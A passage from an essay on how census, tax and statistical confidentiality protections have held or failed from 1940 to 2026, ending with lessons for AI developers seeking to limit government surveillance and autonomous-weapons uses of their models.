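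Celler answered part of this by arguing that figures a company prepared for the FTC were often on a different basis from the census totals, so both sides in a case could spend months trying to reconcile them. He cited a company that had requested copies of its own old census reports for an FTC case. The Census Bureau first quoted $500 for the search and then refused. Scammon conceded the facts but said that the refusal came during a flood of requests after the St. Regis ruling and that the bureau had since returned to its old policy.

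The agencies have the stronger argument on principle, because no fact became immune from investigation. Celler was right that their solution would make some cases slower and more expensive, and a few might fail. But his comparison with tax returns is weak, because penalties for false answers deter few people if nobody is checking. The tax authorities have agents to enforce the rules, while Scammon testified that most of the census reports at issue were voluntary and that he had no such agents for the compulsory ones.

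### The amendment of October 1962

The administration supported the bills as long as Congress kept them narrow. The main bill would have protected copies of "information, reports, and other data", and enforcers feared that this wording might cover a company's ordinary business records. The Budget Bureau asked for the words "census reports" instead, and the Justice Department then had no objection. The FTC remained opposed, although one of its commissioners favoured the Budget Bureau's version. The Chamber of Commerce wanted to protect worksheets and letters as well, but Ryan said that even a sheet attached to the file copy should not be protected.

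Congress adopted the narrow wording, and President Kennedy signed the amendment on 15 October 1962, ten months after the ruling. Since then no other agency has been able to require companies or individuals to hand over the copies they keep of their census reports. The copies are "immune from legal process", and nobody may use them in evidence without the consent of the company or individual concerned.

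The amendment covered only the Census Bureau. Clague told the committee he hoped courts would treat his agency's surveys the same way by analogy. Congress did not give statistical agencies in general a comparable rule, without the old exception, until it passed CIPSEA in 2002.

### What made the difference?

| | Bureau of Mines | Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the promise | A printed form | A statute, and a form that promised more than the statute did |
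| What enforcers obtained | The agency's own files | Copies held by companies |
| Who let them have it | Leaders of the Interior Department | The Supreme Court |
| Who knew at the time | A few officials | Companies, courts, Congress and the press |
| What happened next | Officials kept it quiet | Congress reversed the result |

The Census Bureau's own files stayed closed because of the statute. Goldfield could tell the FTC to consult its lawyers because the law gave him no choice, and a Commerce Secretary who wanted to help could not order him to open the files. Ankeny could only predict what would happen to his surveys. His superiors believed him in March and overruled him in September, and no law he could enforce had changed in between.

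The census statute fell short in the St. Regis case, so it does not explain the recovery. The FTC had to demand copies of the census reports from the companies themselves, so they knew of the threat and could refuse, go to court and complain to Congress. At the Bureau of Mines, one department asked another for the data, and nothing in the records that Anderson and Seltzer describe suggests that anyone told the companies.

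About 25 organisations, including chambers of commerce and trade associations, supported the Census Bureau by sending the committee statements of concern, and the committee's chairman reported a large volume of mail against the ruling. The oil companies were powerful too, and their lawyers won an acquittal without presenting a defence. Powerful respondents seem to help an agency only if they know it needs help.

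Anderson and Seltzer conclude that officials and courts have often been indifferent or hostile to statistical confidentiality when it conflicted with another public need, and that Congress has been much more supportive once a dispute became public. The 1962 amendment fits that pattern. The petrol hearings of 1957 fit it less well, because senators' anger about prices led Seaton to offer the cooperation that Brownell then used. The senators were not discussing confidentiality, and nobody defended it. Congress had also lifted the census law's confidentiality protection in 1942, and newspapers had reported the purpose. Public debate in Congress protects a promise only when the people defending it have more support than those who want to break it.

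Two cases cannot show which of these advantages mattered most, because the Census Bureau had all of them and the Bureau of Mines had none. The two agencies also lost different things. Congress restored protection for copies of records that enforcers could largely reconstruct by asking the same questions again, and it might have been less willing to do so if the FTC had already built cases on the originals. The archives are also incomplete, and any breach that officials successfully hid would not appear in them.

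Ankeny's prediction that companies would stop reporting also went untested. The oil companies apparently did not know the Justice Department had read their returns, so they had no new reason to stop.

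## Have the stronger confidentiality laws since 1962 held?

Officials have kept asking for statistical records since Congress strengthened the census law in 1962. In the known cases, the Census Bureau has withheld individual answers. Agencies with weaker laws have protected their records less well. Since 2025, political appointees have removed some safeguards around the census without changing its confidentiality law.

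### Two tests of the census law

In 1980, four FBI agents came to a census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize documents. By the Census Bureau's own account, an employee held them off until her superior settled the matter with the FBI, and the agents got no confidential information.

Two years later, in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Title 13 protected the bureau's address lists. Denver and Essex County, New Jersey, had wanted the lists as evidence for their claim that the 1980 census had missed some of their residents. A census director in the 1920s might well have agreed to share them, since a more accurate count was unlikely to harm anyone listed, but by 1982 the director no longer had that choice.

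### Energy companies' data, 1991

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects statistics for the Department of Energy, had no comparable law. It required 27 energy companies to answer 7,200 separate requests for information, and the department gave the answers to antitrust enforcers who asked for them, according to Powell's (1981) dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear an appeal by oil companies in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*.

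The EIA nevertheless tried to refuse such a request a few years later. After heating oil prices rose sharply in December 1989 and the Persian Gulf crisis followed, the Justice Department investigated oil companies for price-fixing and asked the EIA for individual companies' figures. The EIA replied that it was a statistical agency and could not let anyone use its data for law enforcement. The Justice Department closed the investigation without the figures.

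The department then reopened the question and decided in March 1991 that the law required the EIA to give any data it collected, including companies' commercial secrets, to any federal agency that wanted them for official use. According to Anderson and Seltzer, the EIA's website still listed the decision as policy until 2005. They do not report whether investigators later collected the figures.

The department that wanted the records also decided whether the law let it have them, as in the Bureau of Mines dispute of 1957. But the oil companies had less reason to feel deceived this time, since Powell had described the practice in a published opinion ten years earlier. The EIA had assumed that statistical work was automatically protected, but the Justice Department found nothing in the statute to support that.

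### Education records after September 2001

Congress weakened the protection for education surveys in the Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act let the Attorney General apply to a court for identifiable records held by the National Center for Education Statistics if they were relevant to a terrorism investigation. The judge hears only the government's side and must grant the order if the application certifies that specific facts make the records relevant. The exception covers all the records the center holds, so it applied to answers students had given before the law changed, much as the wartime act of 1942 applied to answers people had given in the 1940 census.

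Congress put the exception into a new education research law in 2002, and the center's surveys now promise confidentiality "except as required by law". The warning is accurate, but few students will guess what it refers to. They would also be unlikely to learn of an order, because nobody has to tell them.

The Patriot Act also gave investigators broad new powers over other organisations' records, and for some years it was unclear whether those powers covered the census. In January 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the Commerce Department that they did not. The Justice Department, which had opened the energy data in 1991, therefore kept census records confidential even in terrorism cases. The opinion binds officials only until a later one replaces it, but the wording of Title 13 would make a different answer hard to defend.

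### The tables of Arab Americans

In 2004 a Freedom of Information Act request revealed that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security tables showing where Arab Americans lived. One set, from 2003, broke down data from the 2000 census by ZIP code and detailed ancestry. The tables contained no names and the bureau had already published the underlying figures, so nobody had broken Title 13.

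The department said it wanted to know which languages to use on airport signs. Anderson and Seltzer called this explanation "patently absurd". It is at least odd, because the 2000 census had also asked which language people spoke at home, and the answers would have been a better guide than their grandparents' birthplace. The department's actual purpose never became clear.

Habermann, the bureau's deputy director, argued that governments routinely use statistics to make decisions and that almost every such decision leaves somebody worse off. A town that loses residents, for example, loses funding. Anderson and Seltzer accepted this for funding formulas but objected that a table of one ancestry group by postal code, made for a security agency, does not allocate anything. Like the block counts of 1942, it can help officials find people.

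Refusing would have protected Arab Americans only slightly, since the department's own staff could have compiled the tables from public data in an afternoon. But people don't consult Title 13 before deciding whether to answer a census form. Arab Americans had heard that the census would not be used against them, and then they learned that its staff had prepared a list of their neighbourhoods for the department that handles deportations. Critics immediately compared this with 1942.

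The bureau responded by requiring senior officials to approve future requests from law enforcement and intelligence agencies for tables on sensitive groups. This was an internal rule, which a later director could drop.

### One rule for every statistical agency

CIPSEA, the 2002 law for all federal statistical agencies, protects information that an agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes. The agency may not disclose it in identifiable form for any nonstatistical use without the respondent's informed consent. Stronger laws such as Title 13 still apply.

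CIPSEA's protection depends on what the agency pledges. If an agency tells companies that it may share their answers with other departments, the law does not stop it from doing so. The EIA has used the CIPSEA pledge on some of its surveys, but on the forms for others it warns companies that it must give their data to other federal agencies on request. A company therefore has to read each form to find out whether a prosecutor could see its answers.

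Congress re-enacted CIPSEA in the Evidence Act of 2018, which President Trump signed in January 2019. According to Amstat News' *Protecting Privacy and Preserving the Value of Federal Statistics* (2025), the new version also requires statistical agencies to protect the trust of the people who supply information. Protecting that trust had previously been a professional principle, not a legal duty.

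| Law | What it covers | Can investigators get identifiable records? | Maximum criminal penalty for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 13 | Census Bureau records | No | Five years in prison and a fine |
| CIPSEA | Answers given to any federal statistical agency under its pledge | Only with the respondent's consent | Five years in prison and a fine of $250,000 |
| Education statistics law | Education surveys | With a court order, in terrorism cases | Five years in prison and a fine of $250,000 |
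| Tax code, section 6103 | Tax returns and related information | Yes, under listed exceptions | Five years in prison and a fine |

Title 13 and the tax code each set the fine at $5,000, but a general law on criminal fines may raise it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025). That law allows fines of up to $250,000 for an individual convicted of a felony.

Census employees swear an oath that binds them for life. Outside researchers who want microdata must pass a background check, give their fingerprints and use the records only for statistics. Approval usually takes 12 to 24 weeks. The bureau may also swear in staff from other federal agencies, states or private organisations to help with its work. These staff face the same penalties as census employees, but someone who normally works for an enforcement agency could lawfully see census records while on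 loan to the bureau.

The penalties probably deter clerks from selling files or looking up neighbours. They may deter officials less when the order to disclose comes from the top of the government, because the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute and the President can pardon. An official who obeys such an order still runs some risk, since a later administration could bring charges, and that risk may lead a cautious lawyer to ask for the order in writing.

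Anderson and Seltzer were not sure that CIPSEA would survive "a sustained assault" in the name of some important public purpose. They noted that the White House office responsible for protecting statistics ranked low within the budget office, which had taken more than four years to issue guidance on the law. They expected officials to argue quietly, inside the government, about what the law meant.

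### How a German court kept the census out of administration

The West German parliament openly tried to combine statistics and administration in its 1983 census law. The law let local authorities compare people's census answers with the register of residents, which records everyone's official address, and correct the register. Ministries and other authorities could also obtain individual answers, without names. The public protested, and many people asked the Federal Constitutional Court to intervene. The court stopped the census two weeks before it was due to begin in April.

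On 15 December 1983 the court upheld the census questions and the duty to answer them, but struck down the comparison with the register and the main provisions for passing answers to other authorities. It held that the constitution gives each person a right to "informational self-determination", meaning a say in who learns what about them and for what purpose. The state may limit this right only when an important public interest requires it, and only through a clear and proportionate law.

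Normally the state must tell people precisely why it wants their data. The court accepted that a census cannot meet this standard, because nobody knows in advance every question the statistics will help to answer. It let the state collect answers for open-ended use if they stayed within the statistical system. Officials had to separate names from answers early, keep the answers secret and isolate statistical offices from the rest of the administration. If the state had also used the census to check the register, it would have used an exception made for statistics for a non-statistical purpose.

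The 1983 law forbade officials to take measures against a person because of what the comparison revealed, but the court found this safeguard insufficient. A registrar who has learned from the census that a man lives at a different address can hardly be expected to forget it, and the man cannot later prove why an official came to his door.

Congress could lift American census confidentiality by a simple majority in 1942, but the German parliament cannot lift a constitutional right that way. It could still try to persuade the court that some new need was important enough. Even after the ruling, activists campaigned for a boycott when Germany finally held the census in May 1987 under a rewritten law.

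### The 2026 ban on statistical noise

No law can keep people's information confidential if others can work it out from the published tables. Suppose seven adults live on a block. If one table lists their total income as $410,000 and another lists the total for the six citizens among them as $360,000, anyone can subtract to find that the only noncitizen earns $50,000.

A statistical agency can prevent this in three ways. It can withhold one of the tables (suppression). It can publish less detail (coarsening), for example by rounding to the nearest $100,000, so that both totals become $400,000. Or it can add a small random amount to each figure (noise infusion). If each total is off by up to $30,000, the subtraction could produce anything from about zero to $110,000, so a snooper would learn very little.

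The Census Bureau added noise to the 2020 census figures using differential privacy, which lets statisticians calculate how much protection the noise gives. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, of which the bureau is part, banned adding noise to any statistical product. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) also requires the bureau to prefer coarsening and allows it to suppress figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product. It extends to synthetic data and to swapping records between areas, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

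The department's reason was accuracy, and its argument has some merit. Readers know what a rounded figure means, but a figure with added noise looks exact when it isn't. Some users of the 2020 census had complained about this. But rounding loses information too, and in the example it can move a total further from the truth than noise can. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), a briefing by an association of data users, argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, and reports that even critics of the 2020 methods are worried about the order.

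The order does not let anyone see an individual record, and it states that it does not override any law. Title 13 still forbids the bureau to publish figures that identify a person. To obey both, the bureau will have to publish less, particularly about small towns and small groups. Trying to keep the detail will raise the risk of exposure. Johnson and Bowen warn in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves protection back towards the methods of the 1980 census. The bureau has called those methods insufficient, after its staff simulated attacks that reconstructed individual records from published tables.

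So far the damage has mostly been to the statistics. APDU reported in August that one-year results from the American Community Survey, the bureau's large annual survey of households, were delayed indefinitely. The bureau expects to take until 2029 to move that survey fully to permitted methods. It plans to publish a trial version of 2030 census tables in mid-2027.

Accounts differ on how much data will disappear. At a statistics conference on 2 August, census officials confirmed they would withdraw entire data sets, according to attendees' notes described in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart 2026) reported from the same session that the bureau was not discontinuing any product. Both accounts could be right if a survey continues with fewer tables.

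The department's process matters here as much as the change itself. The order took effect at once and without public comment. In *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), Georgetown CCF said it knew of no precedent for overriding statistical agencies' technical judgment in this way. The bureau's director must now also review the relevant law with the department's general counsel before each release. Conservative groups close to senior White House officials had long opposed these methods, so critics suspect a political motive, which Census officials denied.

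The ban does not yet apply to one group of products. The bureau publishes figures on jobs and employers using unemployment insurance records from the states, and some of its agreements with them require it to add noise. It will continue to do so until the agreements are updated. Rewriting a contract with a state is harder for the department than overruling its own statisticians, which it could do with a four-page order, because it needs the state's data.

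### The 2030 census and the people who run it

In September 2026 the Census Bureau invited comments on an overhaul of the next census. The overhaul would drop the questions on race and change who counts as living in the United States, according to *Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity* (Robles, 2026). The new definition would leave some people, mostly immigrants, out of the totals that determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. According to CREW, a watchdog group that opposes the plan, the bureau also proposed to find out people's legal status by asking them or by using other agencies' records. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question because it did not believe the official reason.

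Whatever its merits as a rule about representation, the proposal would also change what the bureau has to protect. A census file that recorded legal status would list the addresses of people immigration officers want to find. Title 13 would forbid the bureau to hand it over, but there would be more pressure to get around the law than there is with a file that doesn't record legal status. Some people would probably not answer the form because they didn't trust the law to protect them. Even lawful tables could be sensitive if they showed how many people without legal status lived in a small area, and the bureau could no longer add noise to obscure those counts.

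The Commerce Department is also trying to join data that its agencies hold separately, Robles reported. There is a good statistical case for this. The Census Bureau already gets tax records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which let it describe incomes more accurately and cheaply than asking everyone would. The law lets the bureau receive such records for statistical work but forbids it to release the individual results. Joining data is therefore compatible with confidentiality as long as the bureau doesn't release those results, but each new link makes the combined file more useful to an investigator.

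Outsiders have trouble checking which way data moves between the Census Bureau and the Department of Homeland Security. CREW asked for the agencies' data-sharing agreements, and the department replied that it could not identify any. There may be none, or the search may have been poor. The reply is not evidence that the bureau has given anyone names.

Officials who would have to refuse an improper request are in a weaker position than they were. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after her agency published poor employment figures, which he called rigged without offering evidence. That dispute was about the content of statistics, not confidentiality, but other agency heads could conclude that they might be dismissed too if they displease the President. An acting director was running the Census Bureau in August 2026. A confirmed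 director has a five-year term, and the President must give Congress written reasons 60 days before removing one.

The Census Bureau has also lost nearly a fifth of its workforce, according to CREW. *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data*, a critical study by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, describes the cuts at statistical agencies as part of a reduction of more than 264,000 federal jobs in 18 months. Most of these people had nothing to do with confidentiality, but their departure may still weaken it, because the FBI's warrant failed in 1980 only when one employee in a local office knew the rule and insisted on it.

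### How tax records reached immigration officers

The one proved disclosure of 2025 involved tax records, which the IRS collects for administrative use and which fall under a different law from census records. Section 6103 of the tax code, which Congress tightened after Watergate, makes tax records confidential but lists many exceptions. One lets the IRS give certain information to federal officers investigating crimes unrelated to tax. Disputes about tax records are therefore usually about whether an investigator has met the conditions for getting them, while disputes about census records are about whether an investigator may have them at all.

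For a request under this exception to be valid, the agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address, identify the officers working on the case and explain why the information is relevant. It must supply an address even when it is requesting one. This rule ensures that investigators ask about someone they have already identified and do not search the tax files for suspects.

In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. Within days, the acting IRS commissioner, Melanie Krause, decided to leave. That summer ICE asked for the records of 1.28 million people. The IRS matched 47,289 of them, about 3.7%, and gave ICE their addresses.

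Two groups of plaintiffs sued in Washington, with different results. Immigrant organisations challenged the agreement itself, but a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel refused to block it in February 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*). According to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, the panel held that the law clearly allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request.

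The other plaintiffs, led by the Center for Taxpayer Rights, challenged what the IRS had actually done. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the sharing policy in November 2025, in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*. The government appealed. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*, an IRS official, Dottie Romo, admitted the following February that for fewer than 5 per cent of the people it had matched, the IRS had given ICE additional address information even though ICE's own was incomplete.

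Kollar-Kotelly then found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", or in about nine out of ten matches. CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* explains that the system accepted any five- or nine-digit number, the format of a postal code, in the address field. The judge's figure is much higher than Romo's, apparently because Romo counted cases in which ICE had received something extra, while the judge also counted addresses that the IRS had released without checking that the request was valid. The IRS had admitted that it made no such check, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Finds IRS Violated Confidentiality Laws by Sharing Taxpayer Addresses* (2026).

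On 8 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the order against the policy, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026). The procedure had let ICE obtain information without supplying an address, naming the responsible investigator or showing relevance, according to Public Citizen, a campaign group whose lawyers worked on the other case. The government complained that the order was hampering criminal investigations. The judges answered that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court", Law & Crime reported. They also warned that IRS staff who wilfully broke the law faced "steep civil and criminal consequences", according to FedScoop.

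The two appeal rulings are consistent. ICE may have an address if it makes a proper request, but the IRS may not hand out addresses in bulk without one. In practice, much of the protection comes from the paperwork. If each investigator handled a hundred cases, ICE would need 12,800 investigators to justify 1.28 million requests. But the limit depends on the IRS's willingness to check the forms, and Congress could remove the conditions.

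The September ruling upheld a preliminary order, so the case is not over. A court in Massachusetts had separately blocked the sharing, and in July the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026) filed a brief in a parallel appeal. The caucus says 115 members of Congress supported the taxpayers in the Washington case. Those members could tell the judges what Congress had meant by section 6103, but they lacked the votes to strengthen it.

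None of this undoes the disclosures. ICE was not a party to the Washington case, and it had received the addresses months before the judge suspended the policy. A person whose address the IRS wrongly disclosed can sue for damages, a right that neither Title 13 nor CIPSEA expressly provides. But someone who has been deported or is hiding from the government is unlikely to sue.

### What the known cases can prove

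The core of Title 13 has held since 1962, as far as anyone outside the government can tell. The Supreme Court enforced it against two local governments, the Justice Department accepted that the Patriot Act had not changed it, and no document or witness has shown that the Census Bureau gave an investigator anyone's answers. These are reasonably good grounds for confidence because they include cases where someone with legal authority wanted the records and failed to get them.

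CIPSEA also has a clean record, but that may only be because nobody powerful has challenged it. It has not yet faced a public fight like the one over St. Regis. The protection of education surveys failed when Congress changed the law, and the EIA's resistance failed because no clear law supported it. Section 6103 did not prevent tens of thousands of unlawful disclosures, but it gave judges grounds to stop more.

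A clean record is also weaker evidence in this field than in most, because officials have claimed one before despite past disclosures. In March 1940 Austin, the census director who opposed the FBI's bill, assured the public that in 150 years the bureau had "never violated the law requiring secrecy". He knew about the disclosures during the First World War, which the law had permitted. In 1975 Joseph Duncan, the government's chief statistician, told his profession he knew of no breach of a confidentiality pledge by federal statisticians. He may have been sincere, since the officials who knew about the Bureau of Mines had kept quiet.

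The disclosure of the names of Japanese Americans in Washington took almost 64 years to become public. After a similar delay, a disclosure made in 1991 would become public in 2055. Secrets may be harder to keep now, because computer systems record who opened a file and more journalists and lawyers are looking for disclosures. The tax case took only months to reach the courts, but newspapers had reported ICE's request before the IRS agreed to it, and the IRS had to answer questions under oath. If a court secretly ordered the release of education records, or one agency quietly gave data to another as a favour, outsiders would not know there was anything to challenge in court.

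## Which protections lasted, and which of them can an AI developer use?

The census statute has the best record of the protections that American statisticians tried, but it never worked alone. It kept census records from the FBI in 1940 because the census director, William Lane Austin, defended it, and Congress restored its protection in 1962 because businesses complained. It had neither kind of support in 1942, when it failed. An AI developer cannot pass a statute, so it needs to know what the other safeguards contributed and which it could set up itself.

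| Protection | Historical record | Nearest equivalent for AI | Can a developer create it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute instead of a pledge | The census law outlasted the Bureau of Mines' promise, but Congress suspended it in 1942 | A law that forbids agencies the use | No |
| A precise definition | St. Regis lost because the law did not mention companies' own copies | A term that names the data and the act | It can draft one, but the customer must sign |
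| Waiver only by the protected person | Company copies have had this protection since 1962 | An outside body that must approve exceptions | Partly |
| Personal criminal penalties | They probably deter clerks more than ministers | A crime of ordering the forbidden use | No |
| Leaders who are hard to replace | Austin's successor worked to open the records | Executives whom the customer cannot dismiss | Yes |
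| Published records of requests | Wartime letters restrained nobody while they stayed in the files | Published contracts and counts of exceptions | Partly |
| Organised outside allies | Businesses helped win the 1962 amendment | Staff, customers, trade associations and civil liberties groups | It can seek them |
| Not holding the sensitive thing | The Dutch population register shows the cost of holding it | Declining to build or deliver a model | Yes |

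### Law, definitions and penalties

Several statistical agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, had no general confidentiality law until CIPSEA in 2002. They relied on policy statements, custom and helpful court rulings, and according to the National Academies, a judge or an executive decision could have overturned their policies. A 1997 government-wide order promised respondents that officials would not use their answers against them "unless otherwise compelled by law", so any law that compelled an agency to hand over the answers would override the promise. An "any lawful use" term has a similar weakness, since it protects people only as far as other laws do.

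A negotiated usage restriction is somewhat stronger than the Bureau of Mines' printed promise, because the developer can sue if the customer breaks it. But the developer and the customer can agree to change it at any time without telling the people it protects.

Even a statute can leave room for argument about what it forbids. In the 1982 case over census address lists, Denver argued that an accurate count of its residents was exactly the statistical purpose the law allowed. The Court answered that Congress had not made city governments the bureau's "monitors". Title 13 also forbids anyone to use census answers to the "detriment" of the people who gave them, and the meaning of that word has been more disputed. Wood cites Habermann's view that the confidentiality provisions do not cover totals. By contrast, Wood notes, Raymond Okamura, a critic of the bureau's wartime role, thought that helping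 the army confine Japanese Americans was plainly to their detriment.

A developer that forbids "harmful surveillance" would invite the same dispute. It would do better to describe an act, for example:

> Customer shall not use the model to search location records of people in the United States unless a court order names the person sought.

An auditor could check whether a search complied with this term by asking for the order. But a term about location records doesn't cover face recognition, so the developer would need several such terms and would have to keep adding to them. Weapons are harder to define. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) saw a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

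A company cannot impose criminal penalties, and a legislature can withdraw them along with the rule they support. When Congress opened education survey records to terrorism investigators in 2001, it also removed the penalties for employees who hand them over. Nobody had used that exception by 2021, according to the National Academies. A developer could ask for a modest substitute, such as having a named official sign a statement each year that the agency has kept to the contract. The official would not risk prison for breaking the contract, but an inspector or a congressional committee would know whom to question.

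### Who can approve an exception?

Under CIPSEA, an agency needs both the respondent's informed consent and the agency head's authorisation to disclose an identifiable answer to an outsider. The Bureau of Mines also asked companies for consent, using a tick box, but no statute made their choice binding, and officials ignored it.

A developer cannot copy this rule directly. A surveillance ban protects millions of people, and asking them to approve an exception would reveal the surveillance. At present the developer usually decides whether to make exceptions, although it is the party that the customer can pay or threaten.

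An AI developer's charter could bar executives from permitting domestic surveillance without the consent of an independent panel. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 that such a limit can help in bargaining because a negotiator who visibly cannot concede is harder to pressure. Edward Goldfield had that advantage at the Census Bureau when he refused the FTC's staff.

The Pentagon would probably dislike such a panel even more than it disliked Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions by telephone. The panel would have to approve or refuse whole categories of use in advance, so that no commander had to wait for its answer. Shareholders or directors could also amend the charter under pressure. That would take longer and be harder to hide than a chief executive's change of mind, but it would still be much easier than repealing a statute.

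### Leaders and allies

A private company has an advantage over a statistical agency because the government does not appoint its leaders. Roosevelt's administration could retire Austin and appoint a director who wanted the records opened, but Hegseth could not dismiss Amodei. The government can still make it expensive for a company to keep an executive who refuses its demands, and investors may then force that executive out. Founders who control enough votes can resist their investors, but the limit then depends on the founders' own convictions, and the public cannot remove them if they abandon it.

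Outside allies can help only if they know about the threat. Businesses knew about it in the St. Regis case, but the oil companies did not in 1957. Anthropic made its dispute public and attracted many supporters, but still lost in the D.C. Circuit.

The businesses that complained to Congress in 1962 were the ones the promise protected, and they could damage the government's statistics by refusing to answer voluntary surveys. Most of Anthropic's supporters are not in that position. A developer's nearest equivalent is probably its own engineers, who can leave, but the ban on surveillance mainly protects other people.

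### The Dutch population register

An agency that has destroyed its forms, or never asked the question, has nothing to hand over when the law or the government changes. Ethelbert Stewart of the Bureau of Labor Statistics once threatened to burn his records before Congress could subpoena them. Anderson and Seltzer note that officials in nineteenth-century Australia had also been willing to destroy completed forms to keep them confidential.

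Before the Second World War, Dutch local authorities kept a card for every resident, with details such as address and religion. The cards formed an ordinary administrative register, and no one had promised residents that officials would use it only for statistics. Germany invaded in May 1940 and took over a working civil service along with its files.

The occupiers then made everyone aged 15 or over carry an identity card and had a large J put on the cards of Jews. Resistance groups forged cards, about 80,000 in the largest operation. But police could check a suspicious card against the register, and a forgery with no matching entry exposed its bearer. Some civil servants altered entries to match the forgeries. The Germans also used the register to find Jews for deportation and men for forced labour.

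On the night of 27 March 1943, a resistance group led by the sculptor Gerrit van der Veen and the painter Willem Arondeus attacked the Amsterdam registry. They wore police uniforms and told the guards they had come to look for explosives. Two medical students injected the guards with a sedative, and others carried them outside so that nobody would die. The group emptied the drawers onto the floor, soaked the cards in benzene and set off timed charges. Sympathetic firefighters were slow to put the fire out, then used as much water as they could to ruin what was left.

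The attack destroyed only about 15 per cent of the records, though it probably saved many Jews from arrest. Informers betrayed most of the group within a week, and the Germans executed twelve people that July. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed a building in The Hague that held a central file on identity cards, killing dozens of people.

About three-quarters of Dutch Jews died in the Holocaust, an unusually high share for western Europe. The register was only one reason. Historians also point to the type of occupation government and the cooperation of Dutch officials. Lau Mazirel, a lawyer who helped plan the Amsterdam attack, opposed registering personal information in general.

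No confidentiality law would have stopped the occupiers, who did not have to obey Dutch law. Leaving religion off the cards would have made their work harder, and it would have taken almost no effort before the war. Later attempts to destroy the cards led to deaths and mostly failed.

A developer can apply this lesson without anyone's permission by withholding what it would later want back. It can refuse to train a model for targeting, or keep the model on its own servers instead of handing over the weights. Once a customer has the weights, the developer is in a worse position than the Dutch resistance, which could attack the building that held the register, because weights can be copied and stored in many places. But refusing also denies the customer harmless uses, just as abolishing the register would have made schools and pensions harder to run. A willing rival may also supply the model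 instead.

Developers also hold sensitive conversations from millions of ordinary users. Deleting them promptly would keep a future government from obtaining them, but it would also leave the developer with less evidence when it suspected a customer of breaking its terms.

### What if the government changes the law?

A government that accepts an "any lawful use" term promises to obey laws that it can help change. A statute protected Americans' answers to the 1940 census, but Congress lifted that protection in 1942. If the Census Bureau had been a private supplier with an "any lawful use" contract, it would have had no grounds to object to anything the government then did with the records.

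Defenders of such terms can reply that changing a law is slower and more public than changing a contract. Opening the census took officials about two and a half years, and newspapers reported the purpose. A developer and an agency can amend a contract by email in an afternoon, and the public may never hear of it. Voters can also remove legislators who pass a bad law. A democracy that wants to limit surveillance should do so by statute.

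The reply is weaker where officials can change what is lawful without a vote. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act. Leaked documents revealed the programme in 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the act had never authorised it. Between 2006 and 2013, an "any lawful use" term would have let the agency run a developer's model on the records, since the agency's own lawyers and a secret court had approved the programme.

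Publicity did not save Japanese Americans either, because few people in Congress spoke for them. The slowness of legislation helps only if a good law already exists. If the law sets no limit, people who want one have to get through the same slow process to add it.

A contract can reduce the problem by tying the customer to the law as it stood on the day of signing, which OpenAI says its agreement does. Such a contract works best alongside a statute, because officials would then need the consent of both Congress and the supplier to remove both limits. Congress might agree in an emergency and the supplier might agree for money, but they would not necessarily do so at the same time.

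### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The most detailed American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense can rewrite itself. The 2023 version replaced one from 2012. The deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved it without needing a vote in Congress.

The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows a person to study the area, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate by itself, as Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service has explained. Senior officials normally have to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

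Congress has mostly responded by requiring notice of changes and exceptions, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026). It requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected length of the waiver. The Pentagon does not have to send another notice if the waiver runs longer than expected.

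This reporting duty is better than the one in Roosevelt's 1942 order because the notice goes to people outside the department who can hold a hearing. But they learn of a waiver only after an official has granted it, and they cannot veto it.

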